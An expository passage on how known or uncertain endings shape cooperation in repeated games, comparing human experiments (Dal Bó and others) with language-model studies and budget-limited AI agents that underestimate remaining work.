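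In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared random termination with a fixed and known number of rounds. In some sessions, the prisoner's dilemma continued after each round with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives an average of one, two or four rounds. In the other sessions, players knew that the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Matching the lengths matters because a higher continuation probability also means more rounds on average, and that alone might change how people play. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, give the percentage of choices that were cooperative:

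| Average number of rounds | Random end | Known end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% |

The two groups behaved almost identically when there was no chance of a second round. In the longer games, people cooperated 16 to 17 percentage points more often when the end was uncertain, although the average number of rounds was the same. The average length alone would not have predicted this difference.

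Backward induction did not predict the players' behaviour accurately either, since they cooperated in 21% of their choices when they knew the game would last four rounds. *SODE* (2026) cites Selten and Stoecker (1986) and Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) for the finding that cooperation often collapses near the end of a game of known length. People tend to start defecting earlier as they play more of these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts human cooperation in the final round at 10% to 20%.

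In games of known length, a model with no final round can predict the early rounds fairly well but the last round poorly. Backward induction predicts the last round much better than the early ones. People behave as if the end hardly matters while it is far off, then respond to it as it approaches. This supports Rubinstein's view, though a player's perceived horizon can also change during a single game.

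Making the end uncertain doesn't guarantee cooperation. The threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example applies when each player is sure the other will start by cooperating. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to follow the punishment strategy or to defect in every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, following the punishment strategy is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both kinds of threshold as players gained experience and found that cooperation can prevail, but only under stricter conditions than either threshold implies. A theorist can use an endless model to find where cooperation is possible, but needs other evidence to predict whether it will occur.

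### What people believe about their own survival

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people the chance of another round, so they act on their own estimates of how long they will live, which can be wrong.

Suppose someone promises a 30-year-old man $100 at age 60 if he is still alive. Ignoring any discount for the delay, the promise is worth $100 in a model where he lives forever, because he is certain to collect. Using the life table's figures, it is worth $87. But if he goes by Laplace's rule, which gives him an even chance of reaching 60, he will sell the promise for anything above $50. To predict whether he sells, the theorist needs the man's own estimate, even though it is badly wrong.

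The economists Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry took survey data in which older Americans estimated their own chances of survival, and checked who later died. On average, those who died had given themselves lower chances than those who lived, so people know something about their own risk of dying. Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle later found that young people tend to underestimate their chances of survival and old people tend to overestimate theirs.

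Laplace's rule errs in the same directions, though this doesn't show that people use it. Neither a model in which people live forever nor a life table matches what they expect, so a theorist who wants to predict how they save or insure themselves would do better to start from their stated beliefs.

### Language models in games that end

Language models make it easy to vary an ending, because an experimenter can change a single number in the prompt and run the game again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered several models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten classic strategies. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each prompt gave the chance that the match would end after any round. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase of the tournament, and weak ones lost them. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o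 mini, cooperated at these rates:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, permanent punishment can sustain cooperation when the game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending, but not when the chance is 75%. Gemini's choices follow this pattern closely. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when the chance of ending was highest, and it disappeared from that tournament by the third of five phases.

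The rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate to 95.7% under the shortest horizon is weak evidence of a change in strategy, although Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the model became almost a pure cooperator. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, most moves are opening moves, so a model that opens by cooperating will have a high cooperation rate even if it would retaliate later. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies gained or lost copies. The fall in Gemini's cooperation rate is too large to dismiss on these grounds, since it defected on nearly every move, including its opening ones.

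Zheng and colleagues repeated Dal Bó's design with six language models. When the prompt said that the game would continue with probability 0, the models cooperated in 33.3% of their choices. When it said that the game would last one round, they cooperated in 16.2%. Both prompts describe the same game, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the rate. Almost all of the difference came from two models. Claude 3.5's rate was 100% under the first wording and 37.5% under the second, and Claude 3.7's was 62.5% and 25%. The average rate of the other four models differed by less than one percentage point between the two wordings. Raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.75 increased cooperation by about ten points among Dal Bó's human players, but the models' average fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.8%.

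Later studies also disagree about how models respond to the horizon. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' cooperation hardly responded to the continuation probability. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models, especially those built for reasoning, gave to others more often when the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99. Changing the discount should have the same effect as changing the hazard on an agent that maximises its expected total. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the continuation probability in a trust game from 0.70 to 0.95. Most models scored highest at about 0.925, where cooperation was also near its highest, and above that the effect differed between models.

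Models also react very differently when told which round is last. Affonso tested 25 models in ten-round games in which the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then not at all in round 10. Assuming endless play could account for its first nine rounds but not the last. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, as backward induction predicts, although it may have been treating each round as a separate game.

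Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, the final round, so concern for future rounds can't explain its cooperation. Affonso interprets this as the model treating cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but he acknowledges that it may just not apply backward induction. If the model values cooperation for its own sake, changing the horizon should matter little, but if it has merely failed to reason back from the end, a hint in the prompt might be enough to make it defect.

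Smaller models seem to fail in the latter way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters changed its strategy when the stated horizon changed, but showed no sign of working backwards from the last round. Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested.

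### Agents with a limited supply of text

A language-model agent often has a budget of tokens or tool calls for a task and must stop when the budget runs out. Its end time depends on its own behaviour, since an agent that writes more at each step gets fewer steps.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know how much of a budget they still need. They had five models work on four kinds of task, including solving box-pushing puzzles, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. For three of the four, they then replayed each model's record up to a given step and asked the model how much more of the budget it would use. The model could answer with a range or say that the task was no longer possible. The warehouse tasks used a similar test with set targets.

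In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that failed, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They generally predicted failure only in the last 20% of the budget. On successful runs, even the best combination's predicted range contained the amount actually still needed no more than about half the time.

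These errors concern how much work a task requires, not the chance that the stream will stop. An agent could know exactly how many tokens it has left and still misjudge whether they are enough. But the errors affect when an agent gives up. A rule that stopped a run once the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

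Lin and colleagues asked for these estimates outside the original runs, so their main results don't show how an agent behaves while its budget shrinks. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) provides some evidence on this. Agents that could see their remaining budget chose different strategies when it was high and when it was low. In one example, an agent without this information kept running direct searches until it ran out of resources, and failed to answer the question. The two agents faced the same limit, so a theorist would need to know what each could see to predict the difference.

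Designers can also give an agent a running count of its remaining tokens. Under the prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent is to receive an update after every step on how many tokens remain and how many the last step used, and it must set a token limit for each step in advance. The updates give the agent an exact count of the tokens left, but the number of steps left still depends on how many tokens it uses in each one.
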